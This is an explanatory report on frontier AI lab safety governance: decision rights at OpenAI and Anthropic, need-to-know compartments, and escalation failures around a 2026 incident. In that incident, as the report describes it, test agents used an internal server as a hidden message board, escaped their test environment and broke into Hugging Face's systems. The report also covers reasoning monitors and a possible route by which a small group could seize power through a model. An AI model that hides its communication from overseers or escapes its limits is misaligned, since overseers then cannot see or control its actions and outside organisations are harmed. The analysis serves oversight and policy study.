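# Selective information sharing and decisions that outrun formal review in AI labs

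## How an AI lab is supposed to make a safety decision

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, regularly have to decide whether to continue training a model, how to test it, whether to let staff use it and whether to release it. Many have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards that each level of ability requires. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features that these frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some arrangement for internal and external oversight. The frameworks can work only if the people involved in a decision have the facts and the review comes before the decision.

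On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about port sweeps, a way of probing computers for openings, inside the company's research environment. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability in which AI agents were using an internal software server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI gives this account in its technical report on what followed in July, when agents in such tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

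To decide well that day, the on-call staff needed to know that around 26 May another internal team had seen an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders in charge of incident response needed to know about the board before OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but the company admits that on 5 and 6 July they did not know it existed or understand the significance of the agents' messages. Everyone involved needed to know who could stop the run on suspicion alone.

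### The decisions and the people who take part

Whether to continue a test is one of the smaller decisions a lab makes about a model. The larger ones are whether to start or continue a training run, whether to use the model inside the company, whether to release it, and whether to pause any of this work.

Testing a model with its safeguards off is also a decision, though a routine one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, because refusals would prevent them from seeing what the model can do. This removes a layer of protection while the test runs.

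Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. The decision to deploy internally can go almost unnoticed because no customer is waiting for the model and no launch date prompts a review. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. They recommended that companies set up a dedicated team and a separate oversight board for it.

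OpenAI had to consider a pause in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Critical is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires the company to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. By then, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its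 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

Carrying out a pause is now quick. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research safeguards include a mechanism that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Deciding to give that instruction takes longer because it involves people with different knowledge and powers.

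Researchers who run the training and the tests usually see odd behaviour in a model first. On-call responders receive the alerts and may have to act within the hour. Safety staff measure models' dangerous abilities and write the reports that everyone above them relies on. An internal advisory group reads those reports, executives decide, and the board oversees the executives. Outsiders cannot always tell who fills these roles. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

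### OpenAI's written process, step by step

Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* is the most detailed public statement of OpenAI's decision rights, meaning who may start, pause, stop or approve an activity. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but does not appear to have published it by early December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the same appendix for detail on deployment governance.

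The first step is to determine whether the framework covers a deployment. It does if the deployment could plausibly reach a danger threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the risks of that threshold. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent for internal use only that substantially advances what AI systems can do. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, has the final say in doubtful cases.

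Staff then run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies.

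A model over a threshold needs a second report, the Safeguards Report, which lists how this deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each risk, evidence of how well they work, and an estimate of the risk that remains. The SAG reviews both reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. High-level models need adequate safeguards before deployment, while Critical models also need them during development, regardless of release plans.

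The SAG only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision within the group. Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation; in OpenAI's phrase, the group cannot "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, sits above leadership and oversees the company's safety and security practices. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision, but Appendix B does not require either of them to approve one in advance. If a severe risk develops suddenly, the company can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, while the SAG's chair coordinates any immediate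 response with leadership.

*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, noted that OpenAI did not name the SAG's members in the framework. It also reported that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair of the Safety and Security Committee and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer sat on it. Altman's absence gives the committee some independence from decisions that are formally his.

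Appendix B assigns the SAG to review every deployment in scope, but it also lets the chief executive go ahead without the SAG. It would therefore be hard to call a release a breach only because it skipped the group. The framework has no similar exception to its requirements that staff run the automated tests before deployment and that a High-level model have adequate safeguards, so a critic would do better to check whether those were met.

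OpenAI has since proposed a stricter process for training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The fullest press account is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Under the proposal, a second team member writes an objection report that looks for holes in the safety argument and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to answer it. The research head or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI said it was still putting these guidelines into practice.

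A veto of this kind creates a review gate, a point at which work must stop until a named person or body approves it. The SAG's recommendation on a deployment is not a gate, because leadership can proceed without it. The rewritten framework will have to specify how the new vetoes work when the chief executive makes all final decisions.

### Anthropic's equivalent

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The policy relies mainly on a periodic Risk Report on all the company's relevant models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide on the development and deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of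 trustees with a say in who sits on the board.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| When a review happens | Before each covered deployment | Every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| Who advises | The SAG, whose members leadership appoints | Internal experts, who draft the report, and staff who comment on it |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee, with or without the SAG | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
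| The board's part | Its committee can review decisions; the board can reverse them | The board and the Trust hear after approval, but must themselves approve if "marginal risk" plays a major role |
| What staff can see | A summary on request, with limits for highly sensitive material | The unredacted report for at least 200 employees; a lightly redacted one for all regular-clearance staff |
| Who changes the rules | Leadership, on the SAG's recommendation | The board, in consultation with the Trust, on a proposal from the two officials |

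"Marginal risk" in the table is the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic evidently thinks its executives should not accept this argument when they are the ones making it.

Anthropic's process gives staff and the board more information and more control over the rules than OpenAI's does. The company can deploy a model internally between two Risk Reports. If it finds that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days from that finding to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must then discuss how the company made the decision to deploy and whether it still looks reasonable. This is a useful check, but it can come after the model is already in internal use. In OpenAI's process, the review comes before deployment, but the chief executive can decide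 without the reviewers.

### Two ways the process fails

These documents are part of each company's stated process, meaning the steps it has told the public, its staff or its board that it follows before making a decision. The stated process includes assurances to the board about how releases work as well as published policies.

A safety decision can go wrong because a participant lacks a fact. Selective information sharing means giving facts relevant to a decision to only some of the people involved in it, whether by design, neglect or deceit. This requires that someone had the facts in the first place. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped during the Hugging Face incident, so nobody knew what monitoring would have caught. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model was not monitored because the company had underestimated it. By contrast, a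 team inside the company had seen the forbidden internet access in May.

Facts fail to reach people for different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

- A deliberate restriction limits information to a chosen group. There are often good grounds for it: OpenAI's own security rules restrict access to systems and data by job function and need to know. The trouble starts when the line shuts out someone who has to review the decision.
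- A warning that was not passed on involves no intention to hide anything. The person who had it may not have seen its importance, or may not have known whom to tell.
- A false statement is harder to discover, because the person who receives it believes the question answered and stops asking. Proving deceit also requires evidence of what the speaker knew at the time.
- A legal bar silences someone who would otherwise speak. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It also lists export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports, so the bar does not always originate with the employer.

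The other kind of failure is a bypass, in which the company makes a decision without a review that its stated process required. In the plainest case, the review never happens, perhaps because nobody sends the SAG a Capabilities Report or because staff treat a much stronger agent as a minor update. A decision can also come before its review. If executives promise customers a release date and the safety tests finish the day after the release, that is still a bypass if the stated process put the review first, even if the reports are excellent.

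A company can also change the rule to fit the decision. This is not strictly a bypass, so an auditor who compares the decision only with the rule in force that day will find nothing wrong. The auditor also has to check when the rule changed and whether the change loosened or tightened the process. Some changes tighten it. When OpenAI announced its rewrite in August 2026, for example, it also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable reinforcement learning runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing.

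Selective information sharing and decisions that outrun formal review make each other more likely. People cannot ask for a review of a decision they do not know is coming. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of the SAG's recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee may review a decision, but neither right helps much if the people who hold it have not heard of the deployment.

When a lab decides quickly, people can miss facts that nobody meant to keep from them. OpenAI evaluated Astra for a few days, reached a conclusion one evening and made a public statement the next day. In that case, the speed served caution. A release decision made at the same pace would give the SAG only hours to read two technical reports, and directors who meet on a fixed calendar might well learn of the decision from the announcement. The directors could still reverse it, but customers would already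 be using the model.

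## Deciding who inside the lab may know

A need-to-know rule limits information to people whose work requires it. Companies usually apply one by dividing their secrets into compartments, each open only to a listed group of staff. A lab that does this accepts that some employees will make decisions without facts their colleagues have. This does little harm for most employees, but a safety reviewer left off a list may unknowingly approve something dangerous.

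### How the rule works in practice

OpenAI's version is the best documented. In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting". Each sensitive project has its own tent, and employees may learn about it only after someone has "read them in". The newspaper's example, retold in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, was the o1 model, code-named "Strawberry" during development. Its developers could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the policy also limited discussion of projects in shared spaces. Code names make such rules easier to follow, because people can book a meeting or label a file without revealing what the project is.

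A lab can also use software to limit who knows about a project. It can keep the project's code in a separate repository, a store of files with its own permissions, and hold discussions in a chat channel that other staff cannot open. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote in his blog post *Reflections on OpenAI* that everything at the company ran on the messaging service Slack. Gizmodo quoted his estimate that he had received about ten emails in his entire time there. Some Slack workspaces required special permission, and OpenAI "closely guarded" the ones with revenue and spending figures, according to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*. In a company that works this way, channel membership determines who has access to information, and someone outside a channel may not know that it exists and so cannot ask to join.

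OpenAI's first information tents seem to have been crude. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The same person added that OpenAI later began giving more people access to the things they needed without opening the rest. This matters for safety review because a reviewer who wants a model's test results doesn't need to know how the model was made. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a careful security officer will withhold both.

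By late 2026 it was clear that OpenAI had applied the rule unevenly. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because most of the code sat in a single repository. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contained neither all its code nor its model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Both accounts, which are compatible, appear in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Restricting who may discuss a project can still leave much of the surrounding code readable to thousands of people.

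Rules that put a project off limits mainly restrain people who are willing to follow them. A safety reviewer will probably not go looking for the project's code, but a spy will. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but they no longer help much now that AI agents can search it.

### What the restriction protects

In October 2026 US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are prosecutors' allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters. If they are true, the threat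 came from someone who had a staff account and a legitimate reason to be in the building, and who used a company search tool to find some of the information. A need-to-know rule has to cover what such a tool will retrieve for each employee, or employees can use the tool to get around the rule.

Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. The five people AsiaOne cites said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Staff argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar point publicly, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Elana Widmann, an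 OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions showed its programme was working. Two people familiar with the matter said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, had recently taken charge of securing internal systems. One of them said that in August he had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to that work.

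The warnings followed a 2023 breach in which a hacker got into an OpenAI employee forum and obtained internal secrets. The company told its staff but not the public, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, which cites a *New York Times* report.

Theft of model weights is the most serious loss because nobody can reverse it. A thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Methods are in one way harder to guard than weights, because a good idea about training may take only a few sentences to explain and an employee can leave with it in their head. A tent therefore covers conversation as well as files.

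The chance that a secret leaks depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, through malice or carelessness, independently of everyone else. If 3,000 people know it, the chance of a leak within the year is 95%. With 60 people it is about 6%, and with 20 it is 2%. Reducing the number of people who know is likely to lower the risk more than any amount of vetting.

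Some of the reasons people give for secrecy inside a lab support it less well. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI tightened its security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. One person close to the security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI denied reacting to any specific breach, as City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* notes. But it had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anyone who can query a released model can attempt this, so keeping OpenAI's researchers out of each other's projects does not prevent it.

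Labs also restrict information to prevent leaks to the press. French-Owen recalled that the media regularly broke news that OpenAI had not yet announced internally. A company in that position will naturally tell fewer people about a launch. But safety reviewers need to hear about unannounced launches early, and an embarrassing news story does much less harm than the theft of a model.

Some information would also be dangerous in anyone's hands. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made this argument early in the company's life, in a message that Willison reproduced. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and progress is sudden, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He was writing about sharing science with the world, but the same reasoning applies inside a company once it has so many staff that telling all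 of them comes close to publishing.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic could still publish what its models had found about encryption. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

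On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. All of this comes from the companies themselves, which did not specify which of their staff had access.

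The rest comes mostly from anonymous sources. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that two people then told Reuters that Google had paused too, and that one of them dated Anthropic's pause to October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every lab had agreed. The joint statement did not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing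 down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Keeping the team small is easy to defend here on security grounds. The flaws are in mathematics that the world's computers already rely on, and replacing it takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own replacement dates from several years away to the first half of 2027. Until others replace it too, each additional person who knows the method increases the risk to people whose systems still use the old mathematics.

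The protection lasts only as long as nobody else finds the same flaws. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The two labs had reached their findings separately, which suggests that a third could too.

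The rules the NSA is reportedly considering matter more for internal review than the pause does. They would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and might let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman accepted the principle in a podcast, saying the government was right to take on the decision of "who sees what when." If the government makes that decision, a lab would no longer fully control its own access lists. One source told Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News, that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

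Reviewers could lose access as well. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities partly to learn what a model can do before releasing it, so the results bear directly on the release decision. If the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had no clearance, they would have to rate a model's hacking ability without seeing the most alarming thing the model had done.

### What a short list costs

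French-Owen wrote that he thought of OpenAI as "an organization that started like Los Alamos", a line Willison (2025) picked out. Los Alamos was the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked there as a young man, later told a story about its secrecy in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*.

The uranium for the bomb came from a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the staff did not know what the uranium was for. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, visited the plant and saw workers moving a container of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way. When they said they saw no reason not to, he asked whether it would explode. Army officers had considered this risk. They knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and had concluded that the plant would never have that much in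 one place. But they did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium, so a much smaller quantity in solution could start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby with radiation.

Los Alamos worked out the safe quantities and sent Feynman to explain them. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had told him that if anyone objected on security grounds, he should reply that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the material behaved. The officer in charge thought about it for a few minutes and gave way, and the plant's engineers changed their design.

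Feynman told this as a good story some thirty years later, so the details deserve some caution, but the mechanism is plausible. The officers left out a fact because they lacked the physics to see its relevance, not because they ignored safety. Anyone who draws up an access list has the same difficulty, since it is hard to predict what an excluded person would have noticed. The remedy also required fairly little disclosure, because Oak Ridge needed to know how neutrons behave in water but did not need to know how to build a bomb.

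When fewer people are told each of two facts, the number who know both shrinks even faster. Suppose that a danger is visible only to someone who knows two facts, for example that a model can get around a certain kind of network barrier and that the company is about to rely on such a barrier. Suppose also that the company has 3,000 employees, about as many as OpenAI had when French-Owen left, and that each fact is known to 60 of them, with the two lists chosen independently. These list sizes are invented for illustration. Any given employee has a 60 in 3,000 chance of knowing each fact, so the average number who know both is 3,000 × (60/3,000)², or 1.2. If each list is cut to 20 people, a third of its original length, the average falls to a ninth of that, or about 0.13.

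| | Average number who know both facts | Chance that nobody knows both | Places on the two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists of 60 | 1.2 | 29% | 120 |
| Two lists of 20 | 0.13 | 87% | 40 |
| Two lists of 20, plus one reviewer on both | 1.13 | 0% | 42 |

Adding the reviewer in the last row restores almost all of the lost overlap and ensures that someone knows both facts. The lists are still about a third of their original length, so most of the security benefit remains. The advantage grows with the number of compartments. With ten lists of 20, nobody would know both facts in about 39 of the 45 possible pairs, on average. One reviewer on all ten lists covers every pair. If a danger depends on three facts, an average of only 0.02 people would know all three, even with lists of 60.

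Real lists are not independent. Executives appear on many of them, which raises the overlap, and a company that deliberately separates two teams lowers it. Someone who knows two facts may also fail to connect them. Facts can fail to reach the right people even without a tent, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. A single reviewer can be ill, busy or wrong, and is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. Having two reviewers would take two more places in the example above and would be worthwhile.

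Accounts of tenting at OpenAI describe annoyance and slow work more than failed safety reviews. City AM reported that the system walled off even senior staff from one another. This is not evidence that a tent has ever caused a dangerous release. Such evidence would be hard to find, however, because the people best placed to notice an error would be outside the tent.

Another objection concerns power more than mistakes, because whoever controls the access lists also decides who is able to object. At OpenAI, the chief executive already has the final say on deployments. If only the chief executive and a few others can see into every compartment, nobody else can compare what the company's models can do with what the board has heard about them.

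An improper plan in a large organisation normally needs the help of many people, some of whom may refuse or complain. This gives some protection, though a crude one. AI agents weaken it, because a leader with capable agents needs fewer employees to carry out a plan and so has fewer to tell. At the extreme, a handful of people could train a model well ahead of any rival's, instruct it to serve their own interests, and use it for political or military advantage while most of their staff did not know it existed. Nobody has shown that a lab has done this, but the possibility is a reason to worry as labs tell fewer staff about their work and agents become more capable.

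A defender of secrecy can reply that theft also concentrates power, possibly in worse hands. A government that steals a model's weights will not submit to the lab's safety board. But preventing theft and letting employees act as a check on their leaders conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly involve different facts. Employees need to know roughly what the company's strongest model can do, who is using it and what instructions it has. A thief wants the weights and training methods, and a lab can usually guard those strictly while being open with its staff about the model's abilities, users and instructions.

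Cryptography is an exception because disclosing what a model can do there is itself a clue. VandeHei reported that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, which could help a rival decide whether to try. Government involvement puts some of the knowledge outside the company. But VandeHei also reported, without naming a source, that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without publicising its role, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It is difficult to rely on a check that few employees and no members of the public can observe.

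### Drawing up the list

A lab has to decide in advance who will have access to every compartment. The calculation above supports including at least two safety reviewers and a member of the board committee that oversees the executives. They should have the test results, the safeguards, the incident records and the plans for using the model, but they generally don't need the weights. They also need a register of all the compartments, under code names if necessary, because they can't use their access to a compartment they don't know exists. Anthropic's practice of circulating an unredacted Risk Report among staff is a precedent for sharing results that a wider group can see.

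New questions will call for reviewers nobody planned for, such as a cryptographer or a virologist. If only the project's leader can admit them, the leader is choosing who reviews their own project. It would be better to let the head of safety add reviewers and let the security team object to a particular person, for example because of a conflict of interest or a failed background check. If the security team objects, it should have to propose a substitute within a day or two. Where the government decides who is eligible, the lab needs to have reviewers with clearances before the finding arrives, because getting a clearance can take months.

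Restrictions also need an end date. Without one, a list of who may know tends to last until somebody ends it, and the people with the best reason to end it are those it excludes. The date can depend on an event. Secrecy about an unreleased product loses most of its purpose on launch day, while secrecy about a flaw in encryption should last until the main systems that use the encryption have switched to a replacement. To extend a restriction past its date, its owner should have to send a new written reason to someone outside the project.

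A restriction that protects a secret can be hard to tell from one that avoids an argument, because people give the same explanation for both. One check is whether an adversary could use the particular fact being withheld from a reviewer. Exploit code is clearly useful to an adversary, but news that a test finished late or a safeguard failed often is not, and a company can usually share such news without revealing the method. The timing of a restriction also helps, since cutting the access list on the day a finding arrives looks different from cutting it the day after a colleague objects to the launch. Security is a poor explanation for a list that includes marketing staff but excludes safety reviewers. Perhaps the most revealing test is to offer the project leader a reviewer who has already passed every security check. A leader worried about theft should welcome the offer, and one who still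 refuses should explain why to the board.

By these standards, the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December look mostly like security measures. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist, told the government, and withheld the methods, which are what an attacker would want. Their refusal to say exactly when they discovered the weaknesses is harder to assess. The dates could show a rival how fast the models are improving, but they would also let outsiders work out how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone.

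## Passing a warning to someone who can stop the work

A safety reviewer with access to every compartment still has to get their findings to someone who can act on them. Escalation means passing a warning to a person with more authority. Labs need it because the people who see a problem first usually can't stop the work themselves. A researcher may be able to end their own experiment but can rarely end another team's. Several people may have to understand a warning, believe it and pass it on before it reaches someone who can stop the work.

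The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented example of this going wrong at an AI lab. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report, so it is the company's own account of its conduct, including its admissions. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and METR and the research group Redwood Research separately reviewed the agents' behaviour.

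### The 54 days before OpenAI stopped the tests

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | Days since the first sighting |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 0 |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the run need not stop | 32 |
| 5 July | Responders opened a security incident after an internal server failed | 40 |
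| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | 42 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in the day before | 52 |
| 19 July | After a new alert, responders began stopping the test runs | 54 |
| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking the tests to the break-in | 55 |

Within a week of the restart on 7 July, test agents left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face and other outside organisations. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found evidence that the company's own agents might have been responsible.

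Staff acted fairly fast once they recognised the problem. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Almost all of the delay was in the weeks before that alert. The May sighting was 46 days before agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and the June alert was 14 days before.

### Where a warning can get lost

Someone has to notice a problem before they can warn anyone about it. OpenAI dates the first post on the agents' message board to 12 May, two weeks before a team saw any of it. Its security tools monitored the research network, but its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused mainly on internal coding work, not on research such as these tests. Better monitoring reduces the number of problems that go unnoticed but doesn't eliminate them. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports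 that OpenAI acknowledged in late September that its latest model had got onto the internet despite newly installed protections. A search of past activity had also found several earlier cases that nobody had caught.

The person who notices something then has to work out what it means. This is difficult during a hacking test because the agents are supposed to look for weaknesses. On 27 June the responders got the facts right, including which test had caused the activity, but they seem to have found the explanation reassuring. An alert caused by the company's own test is less frightening than one caused by a foreign intruder, but finding the cause did not show that the test was under control.

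It is less clear what happened to the May sighting. OpenAI doesn't name the team or describe any report that it made. The team may have filed one that went no further, or it may have seen nothing worth reporting. Much of the May activity took place in training runs and other research work, while the June alert came from a hacking test, so the two groups that knew something may have had little reason to talk to each other. Reports also lose detail when people shorten them, and after two summaries a sighting of agents leaving one another messages can be described as a fault in an internal server.

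A responder who receives a warning has to grade it. The on-call staff in June apparently had no written scale for this sort of behaviour, since OpenAI says it is still developing one. A low grade can do more harm than no grade, because the next person to see the warning finds that a colleague has already dealt with it. OpenAI also writes that the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, but does not identify who received the advice or who made the decision.

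Finally, someone with the authority to decide has to act, and they can act only on what has reached them. On 5 July responders found evidence of a serious compromise of the server. They took it offline, applied fixes over two days and reported a flaw to the software's maker. The tests then restarted. OpenAI admits that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time, although its on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier.

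This gap probably explains the restart. The leaders had the facts that pointed to a damaged server, and if that was the problem, repairing the server was a sensible reason to resume. They lacked the facts suggesting that agents had learned to work together to get around the limits of their tests, in which case the agents could be expected to try again on the repaired server.

### A warning that executives heard

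Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a *New York Times* report of 29 September about an earlier warning that did reach senior executives. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed them, worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

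Reporters saw these messages, so the exchange is well supported. The two workers also told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards. That claim rests on their word, and they spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss sensitive matters.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company is committed to AI safety, takes every report and concern seriously, and has internal channels for raising them. He added that OpenAI needed to improve faster, had slowed some of its AI development, and was strengthening protections for research and testing. In the reply, as 杨 reports it, Pusateri answers the general charge and does not appear to dispute the emails.

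The executives wrote back to the employees and gave a reason, so "overruled" seems more accurate than the newspaper headline's description of them as ignored. The difference affects the remedy. In July, the leaders of incident response lacked a fact that a better reporting system might have given them. The executives who answered the emails already had the warning and put the release schedule first, so sending it to them faster would not have helped.

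Executives may legitimately overrule a safety concern. They hear many, some of them mistaken, and somebody has to decide which ones justify a delay. The reported answer is troubling because it concerned only the schedule, which gave the employees nothing to check. An executive who thought the existing monitoring was adequate could have explained why, and the employees could then have challenged the explanation.

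The employees turned out to be right about the weakness they had identified. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the employees had asked for that kind of monitoring. No published date places the emails before or after the May sighting, and neither account names the executives who replied. Employees said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, with Sam Altman less involved, but this doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails.

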